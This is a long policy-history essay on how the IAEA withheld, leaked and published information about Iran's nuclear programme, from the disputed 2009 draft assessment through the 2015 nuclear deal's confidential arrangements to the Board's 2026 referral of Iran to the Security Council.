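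In early October the Institute for Science and International Security published longer excerpts from the 67-page version. It warned that this was a working document by an unknown author, and that the phrase "the Agency assesses" did not mean the Agency had approved the text. The New York Times then reported that the experts had described their conclusions in the introduction as "tentative and subject to further confirmation of the evidence", according to The Jerusalem Post's *'New York Times': 'Iran has enough info for atom bomb'*. The Associated Press had omitted this caveat. The United States was among the governments complaining that ElBaradei was withholding the assessment, but its National Security Adviser, James Jones, publicly disputed the main finding after it leaked (The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Iran have data to build a nuclear bomb?*).

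Outsiders could not be sure everyone was arguing about the same document. Ravid's sources described an annex signed by the head of the inspection team in Iran, while Jahn saw a draft by senior officials that was still growing. Arms Control Wonk's *Safeguards v. EXPO* (2009), by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, refers to as many as three disputed documents.

The leak was also more serious than the usual early leak of an Iran report. The 67-page version was meant only for ElBaradei and his top lieutenants, but someone let it out of the Secretariat before any official distribution, and an official from a member government showed it to the Associated Press. This suggests that the Agency does not reliably protect the information it withholds.

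### Vetting and the supplier's permission

The Agency explained its rules in a public statement listed under 28 August in the IAEA's *Media advisories* (2009). According to the IAEA (2009), the Director General had described to the Board all third-party information that the Agency had "vetted and corroborated" and that those parties had authorized it to share with Iran.

Vetting is meant to keep false claims from the Board. The Agency admitted that it had "limited means" to verify such information independently, so it compared each item with other sources and its own findings. Its staff had reason to be careful because in 2003 the Agency had determined that American evidence of renewed nuclear weapons work in Iraq was fabricated.

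The permission rule lets a supplier protect its sources and gives Iran a chance to see and answer accusations. But it also lets the supplier veto what the Board learns. A government could hand over intelligence, refuse permission to show it to Iran, and then complain that the Board had not heard about it. It is unclear whether any of ElBaradei's accusers did this.

The statement's wording allowed it to be true even if the draft existed. The promise covered information from third parties, while the draft contained the experts' own conclusions. The Agency added that it had no other information on Iran that had "completed this process", and the draft had not completed it because it was under constant revision. In September the Agency extended the assurance to "assessments", but only to those that had been through the process. ElBaradei could therefore truthfully deny withholding finished work,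 although his critics could correctly say that he had an assessment the Board had not seen.

Reports also had to be, in the IAEA's words, "agreed to by all relevant members of the Secretariat", which in practice allowed doubters to hold a finding back. Lewis quotes an article in the trade publication Nucleonics Week by Mark Hibbs, whose sources said that this had happened. The safeguards department and the department responsible for diplomacy disagreed strongly over whether the evidence was authentic, which kept the allegations from going to the Board in detail that September. Member governments could not tell whether the draft had failed a technical check or been held back by a disagreement between departments.

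### What Amano's annex added

Amano told the Board on 12 September 2011 that he hoped to explain the Agency's concerns in greater detail. His report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011, GOV/2011/65), is dated 8 November. Its annex on "possible military dimensions" covers twelve areas of alleged weapons work. Nuclear Engineering International quoted the report from a leaked copy. The Board derestricted the report on 18 November.

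In 2008 the Director General had told the Board that the Agency had almost no information on whether Iran had designed or made the nuclear components of a weapon. The annex contained several newer allegations:

- Documents linked the green salt project to the missile project, and so connected nuclear material with the new payload.
- In 2003 Iran set off a hemispherical explosive charge from many points at once, a technique that can compress the core of a bomb.
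- In 2000 Iran installed a chamber at the Parchin military complex that could contain an explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosives.
- In 2008 and 2009 Iran modelled on computers how a bomb's uranium core would behave under shock.
- After 2004 Iran may have continued work on a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction.

The Secretariat concluded that Iran had run a "structured programme" until the end of 2003 and that some activities "may still be ongoing". It also reprinted the missile payload analysis from the February 2008 briefing. Experts had considered alternatives such as a chemical warhead or a satellite and judged a nuclear payload the most likely. The public saw this analysis almost four years after member governments did.

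The annex omits the two most newsworthy claims from the 2009 draft. The Secretariat did not repeat the claim that Iran could design and produce a workable bomb. It also did not mention Khamenei's alleged endorsement, writing only that "senior Iranian figures" featured in the command structure.

### How the Agency graded its sources

The Secretariat judged the information behind the annex "overall, credible". It had received material from more than ten member states in addition to the alleged studies, and had questioned the state that supplied those studies about its forensic tests. Staff had also collected satellite images and scientific papers and interviewed people involved, including a member of the smuggling network that sold Iran centrifuge technology. The sources were consistent in technical content, names and dates, and Iran had confirmed some of the people, places and organizations.

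Readers can also see roughly how well supported each allegation was. The Secretariat attributed the 2003 explosives experiment to one unnamed member state and the computer modelling to two. It had confirmed that a foreign weapons expert worked in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, and its three separate routes of confirmation included an interview with him. This detail is much more useful than a general assurance that the Agency had vetted everything.

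"Overall" describes the whole collection, and a credible collection can include a false document. Agreement among governments is also weaker evidence if they shared intelligence or relied on a common source. The Secretariat called its sources independent but did not name the governments, so readers could not check this.

Iran called the documents forged, arguing that electronic files are easy to manipulate, and dismissed the material on a warhead firing system as "an animation game". The Secretariat answered that the documentation was too extensive and complex to be a likely forgery. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole archive was invented, but a weaker one to the suspicion that someone added a few false pages to genuine ones. In 2009 IPS reported evidence suggesting that some key documents were "fabricated or doctored". Porter (2009), in *Leaked Iran Paper Based on Intel that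 Split IAEA*, argued that the safeguards department had suspicions about recent weapons work but no real evidence. The annex relied partly on the same documents, so the objection still applied to them, but not to the information other governments had since provided.

Iran's conduct weakened its defence. Between February and May 2008, the Agency showed Iran documents from the alleged studies, and Iran replied with 117 pages that dealt mainly with the documents' form and format. At a meeting in Tehran that May, Iran agreed that the payload information, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme. After August 2008, it stopped discussing the subject substantively.

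### The final assessment of December 2015

Iran agreed in July 2015 to answer the Agency's questions by that autumn. Amano issued the results on 2 December in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (GOV/2015/68). The table compares the main allegations with the Agency's conclusions four years later.

| Allegation | Basis given in 2011 | Conclusion in 2015 |
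|---|---|---|
| Organized programme | Member states, Iran, the Agency's own work | A suitable organization existed before the end of 2003; later work was uncoordinated |
| Secret uranium source | Alleged studies, member states | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had since declared |
| Bomb design from the smuggling network | Interview with a network member | No activity directly traceable to it |
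| Fast detonators | Alleged studies, Iran's own statements | Relevant to a bomb, but civilian and conventional use is growing |
| Multi-point explosives | One member state for the 2003 experiment | Relevant to a bomb and to a few other uses |
| Parchin chamber | Member states, satellite images, an expert's publication | Evidence does not support Iran's account of the building |
| Computer modelling | Two member states for 2008–2009 | Iran did it before 2004 and in 2005–2009, but incompletely |
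| Neutron initiator | Several reports from member states | One indicator weaker than the Agency had thought |
| Missile payload | Alleged studies | Two of the workshops named in the documents exist |

The Agency concluded that Iran had made a "coordinated effort" before the end of 2003 and had carried out some activities afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills. The Agency had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009, so it did not support the 2011 annex's suggestion that some of the work might still be going on.

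The inquiry helped each side on some points. In 2011 the Agency had reported that Iran's stock of uranium metal and waste at one laboratory was 19.8 kilograms short of the declared 270.7. It later decided the difference was within the normal uncertainty of its measurements and accounts. It also corrected the site of the 2003 explosives experiment from "the region of" Marivan to a location called "Marivan". Inspectors examined Parchin under separately agreed terms. Iran said it had always used the building there to store chemicals for explosives, but the Agency's samples showed no trace of them.

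The Agency knew little more about several of the twelve areas than it had in 2011. It had received no additional information on procurement, preparations for a nuclear test or the warhead's firing system. Sanger and Broad (2015), in *Nuclear Agency Says Iran Worked on Weapons Design Until 2009*, attributed the findings to partial answers from Iran. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015) stressed the absence of credible indications after 2009. Readers could compare both accounts with the original after the Board released it on 15 December. In January, Iran sent its own assessment, which the Agency circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Dated 7 January 2016 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2016).

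The Agency may have been too cautious. In January 2018 Israeli agents took about half a ton of nuclear files from a warehouse in Tehran. FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), a monograph from a Washington think tank critical of the 2015 nuclear deal, argues that by 2003 Iran had designed a nuclear weapon and planned to produce five warheads. It quotes researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center who judged that the Agency's final assessment, in 2015, "unfortunately, was not correct". Israel had an interest in what the files contained, but according to FDD, American and British intelligence officials considered them genuine. If the files are reliable, the 2009 draft was closer to the truth about Iran's design knowledge than the final assessment.

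### The costs of withholding and releasing

By withholding the draft, ElBaradei avoided committing the Agency to conclusions that its own staff disputed. But leakers decided which parts the public saw. The Associated Press received excerpts from an outdated version, and its readers did not learn that the experts considered their conclusions tentative. Platts, the publisher of Nucleonics Week, obtained specific allegations on condition that it not reveal them. Iran had to answer quotations from a document it had not seen. According to Zargham, in *Report says Iran has data make atom bomb*, the New York Times suggested that the leaks might be meant to press ElBaradei into releasing the assessment. Lewis thought that suppressing information that so divided the Agency was bound to cause infighting, and that infighting produces leaks.

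Releasing the annex created different risks. The Secretariat withheld the names of the governments that had supplied information, but it described the foreign expert's specialty, his years in Iran and his stated work on tiny industrial diamonds. People in his field could probably have recognized him. The man who supplied the original files was in far greater danger, although the details of his case came from intelligence officials, not the Agency.

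Publishing the annex also revealed to Iran which building at Parchin interested the inspectors. After the Agency asked for access in February 2012, satellite images showed work to cover the main building, demolish five other structures and scrape the ground. Iran seems to have acted in response to the request, but it had known about the Agency's interest since November 2011. The Agency concluded that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. Asking for access before publishing the location would have been safer, though Iran might have refused or altered the site anyway.

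Iran also had to defend itself without seeing the original documents or knowing which governments had supplied them. The Board adopted a resolution on Iran in the same month as the annex, but the Agency took four years to report that some of the evidence was weaker than it had seemed. Iran can reasonably object to that sequence, though its objection would be stronger if it had used its earlier chances to respond.

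ElBaradei was probably right not to publish the draft in 2009, given the dispute over authenticity and the experts' own caveats. He was less justified in letting the Agency answer as if no such assessment existed. He could have told the Board that his staff had drafted one, that they disagreed about whether key documents were genuine, and that he would report again by a fixed date. This would not have exposed a source or committed the Agency to a conclusion. Amano's annex was better than silence because, for many of the allegations, it showed readers how many sources supported them. Grading each allegation separately would have improved it further, since the 2015 findings supported some allegations more than others.

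## The 2015 nuclear deal: confidential arrangements and a dispute over detail

The December 2015 final assessment of Iran's weapons work was part of a larger bargain. On 14 July 2015 Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The limits took effect on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium.

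The text of the deal was public, but the terms for inspecting the military site at Parchin were confidential, as were the parties' later decisions on what the limits meant. From early 2016 the Agency also gave governments fewer figures on Iran's programme.

### The Parchin arrangement

On the day of the deal, Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization signed a "road-map" for settling the Agency's questions about past weapons work. The IAEA (2015) published the road-map, including a reference to "another separate arrangement regarding the issue of Parchin", so the public knew that the arrangement existed but not its terms. Amano needed an agreement on access because Iran had kept inspectors out of Parchin since 2005 and the road-map required him to report by 15 December.

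In August, while the US Congress was reviewing the deal, Amano told Republican senators that he was obliged to keep the document confidential, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports*. Article 5 partly supports him, at least for details of a military building that the Agency learns through safeguards. But the Agency had already briefed the six powers on the arrangement (Associated Press' *AP Exclusive* (2015)). They were not parties to it, and Article 5 makes no exception for them. Iran may have agreed to the briefing, or the Agency may have described the terms without handing over the text.

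On 19 August the Associated Press reported that Iran would use its own experts to inspect the site. It had seen a draft labelled "separate arrangement II". It then cut some of the details from a later version of the story, drew heavy criticism, and released a full transcript the next day, as Washington Examiner's *AP releases draft side deal between Iran and IAEA* (2015) recounts. The news agency's source had not let it keep a copy, but had let it transcribe the whole text. According to Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran* (2015), the two sides agreed on these steps:

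- Iran would give the Agency photographs and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns".
- Iran would provide seven environmental samples, taken inside one building and at two points outside the complex.
- Iran would use its own authenticated equipment, but would follow the Agency's specifications and use its containers and seals. The Agency would ensure that the work was technically authentic.
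- Amano would then make a public visit as a guest of the government, accompanied by his deputy for safeguards.
- The two sides would hold a one-day technical meeting.

The transcript supported the first story's main point, because Iran would supply the samples from a site where it was under suspicion. It also showed that the Agency would not simply accept whatever Iran sent. The draft did not specify whether inspectors would watch the sampling in person, by camera or not at all. The Wisconsin Project's *Parchin a Troubling Precedent for Inspections in Iran* went further than the draft by saying that inspectors would have no physical access to Parchin.

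There was also some doubt about the draft itself. The transcript gets the country's name wrong, calling it the "Islamic State of Iran", though this may be a copying error. In the first story, one official said the draft did not differ "substantially" from the final version, and a day later two officials said it did not differ at all. The US government responded that it had confidence in the IAEA (VOA's *Document* (2015)). Amano could not publish the final text to correct any mistakes in the coverage, because he had promised to keep it confidential.

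Later events matched part of the draft. On 20 September Amano entered the building with Tero Varjoranta, his deputy for safeguards, whom the draft names as the Agency's signatory. They saw signs of recent renovation but no equipment. In its report of 18 November, the IAEA confirmed that the sampling had taken place in the days before the visit, the order set out in the draft. But it did not say who had taken the samples, how many there were, or whether inspectors had watched, so a government relying on that report could not settle the question that had caused the argument in August.

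The samples cast doubt on Iran's account of the building, which is a point in favour of the arrangement. But they could not show what Iran had removed during years of work at the site.

### What the Joint Commission allowed

The parties to the deal set up a Joint Commission, with a representative from each, to supervise how they carried it out. Under the deal, the commission's work was confidential unless it decided otherwise.

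The first public warning about its decisions came from David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security. In May 2016, he wrote in *Update on Iran's Stocks of 3.5 Percent Low Enriched Uranium* (Albright, 2016) that Iran might be seeking an exemption for uranium it should already have diluted or shipped abroad. In July, a Russian diplomat told the news agency TASS that the enriched uranium found in pipes and other equipment exceeded the 300-kilogram limit.

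*JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 2016), published on 1 September, described several decisions that the Commission had taken by Implementation Day. It covers four of the deal's limits, including one on hot cells, which a state can misuse to separate plutonium.

| Limit in the deal | What the Commission reportedly allowed |
|---|---|
| 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms | Iran did not have to count uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste |
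| All uranium enriched to nearly 20% to be in fuel elements | Some could remain as laboratory contamination that was judged unrecoverable |
| Hot cells no larger than 6 cubic metres without the Commission's approval | Iran could keep using 19 larger ones |
| 130 tonnes of heavy water | Iran could store the excess in Oman, still under its control |

A senior official told Albright and Stricker that some Iranian facilities would otherwise not have complied with the deal on Implementation Day. The two did not name their sources and did not know how much uranium was involved. Reuters could not independently verify their account (Reuters' *U.S., others agreed to*).

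The hot cells were the weakest part of the complaint, since the deal explicitly let the Commission approve larger ones. The uranium in waste was more serious. The deal allowed exemptions, but Albright and Stricker argue that they were meant for reactor fuel Iran might make later, not for material it already had.

The State Department's spokesman, John Kirby, answered questions the same day (Iran Watch, *State Department Spokesperson John Kirby Addresses ISIS Report on JCPOA Exemptions*, 2016). He denied that the Commission had loosened any commitment or granted any exception that would let Iran keep excess material it could use in a rush to build a bomb. He said Iran had never exceeded 300 kilograms of "usable" low-enriched uranium. A reporter read out the limit and pointed out that it did not include the word "usable". Asked repeatedly whether the Commission had granted "exemptions", Kirby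 replied that its work was confidential. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *In response to reactions over our JCPOA exemptions paper*, government officials had told its staff to call the decisions exemptions, not exceptions.

Kirby's answer had a reasonable technical argument behind it. If nobody can recover the uranium from a drum of contaminated waste, Iran cannot enrich it further. Albright and Stricker reply that a government determined to build a bomb might recover uranium that would not normally be worth the effort. To decide between these arguments, an outsider would need to know how much uranium there was, in what form, and who had judged it unrecoverable.

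Kirby also said that the administration had briefed Congress often and comprehensively on the Commission's work. Albright and Stricker confirmed that the administration informed Congress of the main decisions, in confidence, on Implementation Day. They objected that this confidentiality prevented both Congress and the public from exercising proper oversight.

### The documents come out

At the request of Federica Mogherini, the EU foreign policy chief who coordinated the Commission, the Agency circulated eight Commission documents for general distribution on 23 December 2016, under the title *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). Iran's foreign ministry posted seven documents on its website the same day (IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016)).

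The documents confirmed the central claim about uranium. Press TV (2016) quotes a clause under which existing solid waste contaminated with low-enriched uranium and "deemed unrecoverable" was not part of Iran's stockpile. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) reports that Iran had more than 100 kilograms of solid or liquid waste containing such uranium when the parties concluded the deal. That figure may be the weight of the waste rather than of the uranium in it, so it does not show how far Iran would have exceeded the limit without this exclusion.

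The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), dated two days before Implementation Day, had also approved larger hot cells. Two of them, at Tehran's research reactor, each measured 2.41 by 1.84 by 3.63 metres, or about 16 cubic metres, which is more than two and a half times the normal limit. The approval required the IAEA to continue verifying how Iran used the cells, which partly answers Albright and Stricker's question about whether inspectors visited them regularly.

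Mogherini's office described the documents as "merely providing clarifications", but did not explain why they were being published then (VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities* (2016)). Asharq Al-Awsat reported that two officials from one of the negotiating powers had told the Associated Press the aim was to show unity in the face of criticism. The Weekly Standard's *U.N. Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed* cited reports that the incoming Trump administration meant to release them anyway, and noted that senior Democratic senators also wanted them published. In a statement to a House committee, Albright credited the publication partly to pressure from groups like his own.

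In its next decision, on 10 January 2017, the Commission dealt with uranium stuck in the equipment of a plant at Isfahan that had turned enriched uranium into powder. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) excluded material judged unrecoverable from the limit, provided that for 15 years Iran built no facility able to recover it. The Agency published an addendum to the December documents on 12 January, presumably containing this decision, whereas the first documents had stayed confidential for more than eleven months.

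### What disappeared from the Iran reports

The Secretariat's Iran reports of 18 November 2015 and 26 February 2016 show how much detail it removed when the deal took effect. The second report is the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016).

| Subject | November 2015 | February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 pages | 7 pages |
| Low-enriched uranium | 8,305.6 kg still held as uranium hexafluoride, out of 16,141.6 kg produced | Stock "has not exceeded 300 kg" |
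| Uranium enriched up to 20% | 447.8 kg produced, with an account of where it went | No figure |
| Conversion and reactor fuel | Quantities at each plant, number of fuel items made | No figure |
| Advanced centrifuges under test | Number of each model | Research stayed "within the limits" |
| Centrifuges at the main Natanz plant | 12,156 | 5,060 |
| Environmental samples at enrichment plants | A conclusion for each plant, with the date of the latest results | Nothing |
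| Heavy water | No stock figure | 130.9 tonnes, then below 130 |

The Board derestricted the first report after 8 days and the second after 12, so its practice on publication had hardly changed. But the Secretariat had left out figures it used to include, so neither member governments nor the public could get them from these reports.

Readers could check the older figures themselves. The Iran Primer's *UN* (2015) put Iran's low-enriched uranium in November 2015 at the equivalent of 12,639.6 kilograms, the sum of 8,305.6 kilograms still held as uranium hexafluoride and 4,334 kilograms that Iran had fed into the powder plant. In February 2016 the Secretariat reported only that the stock was below the limit, so readers had to trust the result without knowing the quantity. They also did not know that the Commission had excluded some of the waste from the count. A footnote disclosed that the stock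 included 20 to 40 kilograms that Iran considered "recoverable" from the powder plant, but did not mention any unrecoverable material.

The February report was more informative about heavy water. It showed that Iran went over the limit on 17 February and shipped 20 tonnes out of the country a week later. Heinonen still questioned the accounting in *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water*. US officials said the shipment was waiting in Oman, but the Agency usually counts material in a country's inventory until another country acknowledges receiving it.

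### The critics and Amano's reply

Heinonen set out wider objections in FDD's *The IAEA's Latest Report Falls Short* (2016). He objected that the Secretariat had indicated that Iran was complying but had not given the details needed to see how it knew. It gave no uranium inventories, no numbers for centrifuge rotors, and no indication of whether inspectors had used their new right to visit undeclared sites. He also warned against relying too much on the new online enrichment monitors, which show that a plant is enriching uranium but do not measure how much it produces.

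Some of the details on Heinonen's list were already missing before the deal took effect. The November 2015 report had no rotor numbers, and Heinonen himself noted that the Agency had been silent on some of the other subjects for years. His case is strongest on the uranium inventories, which the Agency had reported in detail until the deal took effect. In November 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security wrote that the Agency's sparse reporting "borders on deception by omission", according to the Washington Examiner's *Gaps In U.N. Reporting of Iranian Nuclear Activity Could Test Trump Administration*. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, welcomed Iran's record in *Iran Continues to Comply with the Nuclear Deal* but called it "unfortunate" that the IAEA did not report publicly on every restriction.

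A US official quoted in Al-Monitor's *What's behind IAEA's change in reporting?* (2016) was less concerned, saying, "We get what we need." But the United States had a seat on the Joint Commission and its own intelligence services, so the shorter reports probably mattered most to governments that had neither.

Amano answered the critics on 7 March 2016. In Iran Watch's *IAEA Director-General Yukiya Amano Comments on IAEA's Reporting Requirements on Iran* (2016), he called the criticism a misunderstanding, because "the basis of reporting is different". The old UN and Board resolutions had lapsed, and the new ones required him to report on the commitments in the deal. He said he would include "the details which the agency considers necessary".

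The mandate had changed. Under the old resolution, the Security Council asked for all the Director General's reports on safeguards in Iran (UN Security Council's *Report of the Director General of the IAEA* (2015)). Under the new one, it asked for regular updates on Iran's commitments, and for a report at any time on any issue of concern that directly affected them (UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016)). This explains why the Secretariat dropped long passages on Iran's failure to suspend enrichment, since the Council no longer demanded suspension, but not why it left out the size of the uranium stock, because the cap on that stock was one of the commitments the Director General had to report on.

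A year later, Amano showed that the mandate allowed more detail. In February 2017 the Agency reported the size of the stock for the first time since the deal took effect, which the United States praised and Iran criticized (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran* (2017)). The stock contained 101.7 kilograms of uranium, according to the text reproduced by IRNA (2017). This was about half the limit of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. The Agency also noted that it had counted the stock according to the Commission's decisions, which were public by then.

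The resolution had not changed in the meantime, so leaving the figure out had been a choice. It is unclear why Amano reversed that choice. Publishing the Commission's documents had removed one obstacle, and a new American president wanted more openness.

The improvement did not satisfy the critics. In September 2017, *Analysis of the IAEA's Seventh Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2017) still found "little detail". FDD quotes Amano explaining his approach in April 2019: "If we don't have problems, we don't share the information". His disclosure of the heavy water excess fits that principle. But when the Agency reports nothing, readers cannot tell whether inspectors found nothing or did not look. In August 2017 an IAEA official told Reuters that the Agency had not asked to visit any military site since the deal took effect, because a refusal might give American leaders an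 excuse to abandon the deal. From November 2017, the Secretariat repeatedly reported that inspectors had visited every location they "needed to visit", which let the Agency decide what was needed.

### What confidentiality gained and what it cost

Confidentiality may well have helped the IAEA get into Parchin. Iran had kept inspectors out for a decade, yet Amano was inside the building ten weeks after the date on the draft arrangement. But Iran also had a much larger incentive to cooperate, because the deal required it to carry out the road-map and promised relief from sanctions. The public evidence cannot show whether Iran would have refused the same terms if they had been published from the start.

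Secrecy seems to have mattered less once the parties had agreed. Iran went ahead with the arrangement at Parchin a month after the Associated Press published the draft. The Commission reached its next decision within three weeks of releasing its documents, some of which Iran had posted itself. These cases suggest negotiators can bargain in private and publish the result, but they don't show whether the prospect of publication would have made Iran less flexible.

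It is also unclear whether the deal included a promise of shorter reports. Iran had a motive to seek one, since it had wanted less detail for years, and in June 2016 its ambassador again demanded that the Agency protect Iranian secrets (Iran Times' *Holes in report* (2016)). But this doesn't show that Iran was promised shorter reports.

The effect of the secrecy on public trust is hard to measure. The United States left the deal in May 2018, but the deal's critics had many other objections, so the secrecy cannot explain the withdrawal. Governments could have explained the terms themselves, but the secrecy allowed a leaked draft and a report based on unnamed officials to give the public its first account of them. When the Commission's documents appeared, they supported part of an account that the US government had disputed for months.

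Some of this damage was avoidable, because publishing the rule for counting uranium in waste and the size of the stock reveals nothing about centrifuge design or military buildings. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* argued that the Agency could report more and the Commission could change its secrecy rules without renegotiating the deal. The following winter, the parties published the rule and the Agency published the size of the stock while the deal remained in force, which supports that view.

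## Iran reports and war, 2023 to 2026

After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gradually abandoned the deal's limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying its additional protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it makes and tests centrifuges. It also began accumulating uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which no other state without nuclear weapons has done. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, continued to report to the Board every quarter. Iran was attacked in June 2025 and again in February 2026, each time within two weeks of a major report, and it now accuses the Agency of helping the attackers.

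### The Fordow leaks of February 2023

In early February 2023 the press obtained a restricted IAEA report about an undeclared change Iran had made to the centrifuges at its Fordow enrichment plant. On 6 February the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, protested that the IAEA "cannot operate like that" and blamed Western politics, according to the Russian news agency TASS in *Russian diplomat recommends IAEA refrain from making Iran-related documents public*. TASS described the episode as a decision by the IAEA to publish the report, but Ryabkov himself spoke of a leak.

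Later that month, news reports disclosed that inspectors had found uranium at Fordow enriched to about 84 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Iran protested too, and denied trying to enrich beyond 60 per cent. The inspectors had found particles, which show that some uranium reached that level but not that Iran had collected any. The Agency's later inventories of Iran's stock have no category above 60 per cent. The leak could easily mislead readers, as the news about particles at Natanz had in 2003.

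### The assessment of 31 May 2025

On 21 November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, as the IAEA recalls at the start of the report he issued on 31 May 2025, GOV/2025/25. On 6 June, three days before the Board met, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, gave a detailed account of its 22 pages. The Agency had examined four places:

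- **Lavisan-Shian.** In 2003 Iran used natural uranium to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb, and tested them in scaled-down explosive systems.
- **Marivan.** In the same year Iran carried out four explosive tests with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It also planned a test that would have contained nuclear material, but the Agency does not know whether that test took place.
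- **Varamin.** Iran ran a pilot plant for uranium conversion there, then closed and cleaned it in late 2003 and 2004.
- **Turquzabad.** Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment from the earlier programme in this open-air store in Tehran from 2009 to 2018. The Agency does not know where it is now.

The Agency concluded that the first three sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. Its 2015 final assessment had already described organised weapons research before the end of 2003. The main new finding was the undeclared uranium, including about 10 kilograms of metal that Iran had produced at a Tehran laboratory. The Agency could not tell whether Iran still had this metal, had used it up or had mixed it with declared material.

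The Agency also wrote that it had found no credible indications of such a programme in 2025. Iran quoted this sentence prominently in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated on 3 June. Iran argued that the Board had closed the whole subject in 2015 and that the Agency no longer considered two of the four sites outstanding. But Albright and colleagues point out that the Agency explicitly distinguished "no longer outstanding", the phrase used to end Egypt's case, from "resolved".

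Iran's main complaint was that the assessments came "entirely" from documents Israel supplied. This is only partly convincing, because inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Marivan, Varamin and Turquzabad. Iran accepts that the particles were there and says saboteurs probably planted them. Even if they did, the particles are still physical evidence that inspectors collected themselves.

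In the same circular, Iran published figures from the restricted implementation report for 2024 to support its claim that it was cooperating. According to these figures, 493 of the Agency's 682 inspections in a group of 32 states took place in Iran, where it also spent €22.6 million of its regular budget. Iran also quoted the Secretariat's conclusion that the country's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 2024.

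### Non-compliance and the first attacks

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over its failure since 2019 to cooperate on undeclared material and activities, according to the resolution text quoted in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The Board also found, under Article 19, that the Agency could not verify that no diversion had occurred, but it did not yet report Iran to the Security Council.

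On the same day, Iran told the Agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and continued until 24 June. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June.

Each side now blames the other for the end of inspections. The IAEA says it stopped work when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Press TV (2025) described the law as a protest against the Board's resolution, which it said the attackers had used to try to justify the strikes. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The attacks therefore interrupted inspections, and Iran's later decisions prolonged the interruption.

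Some inspections resumed at the end of August, when inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures covering every declared facility. On 28 September, the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force. On 20 November, the Board asked Grossi to include the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium in his reports. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

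### The Isfahan tunnels and the second war

By 27 February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities. In his report that day, Grossi confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats had already said so, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax.

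The Agency had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, and on 6 February it had asked Iran to let inspectors check the uranium there. Iran answered the same day that it was "untenable" to expect normal safeguards in the circumstances. It also said the tunnels and the new enrichment plant had been attacked.

On 28 February, one day after the report, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Agency stopped its inspections for a second time. The Board released the report on 4 March, while the fighting continued.

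In late June, Grossi said that inspectors would eventually reach Iran's enrichment sites under an interim memorandum between Washington and Tehran (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). Inspectors had not reached the sites five months later.

### The referral of 9 September 2026

In his next report, on 1 September, Grossi described Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency". Eight days later the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger), with 8 abstentions (Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). That totals 34, so one of the Board's 35 members evidently did not vote.

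The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, before the first attack, over older undeclared locations. In June 2026 it adopted a separate resolution telling Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Even specialists can confuse the two decisions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) wrongly dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites. The difference matters because Iran can more easily portray itself as the victim if its only offence was keeping inspectors out of buildings that other countries had bombed.

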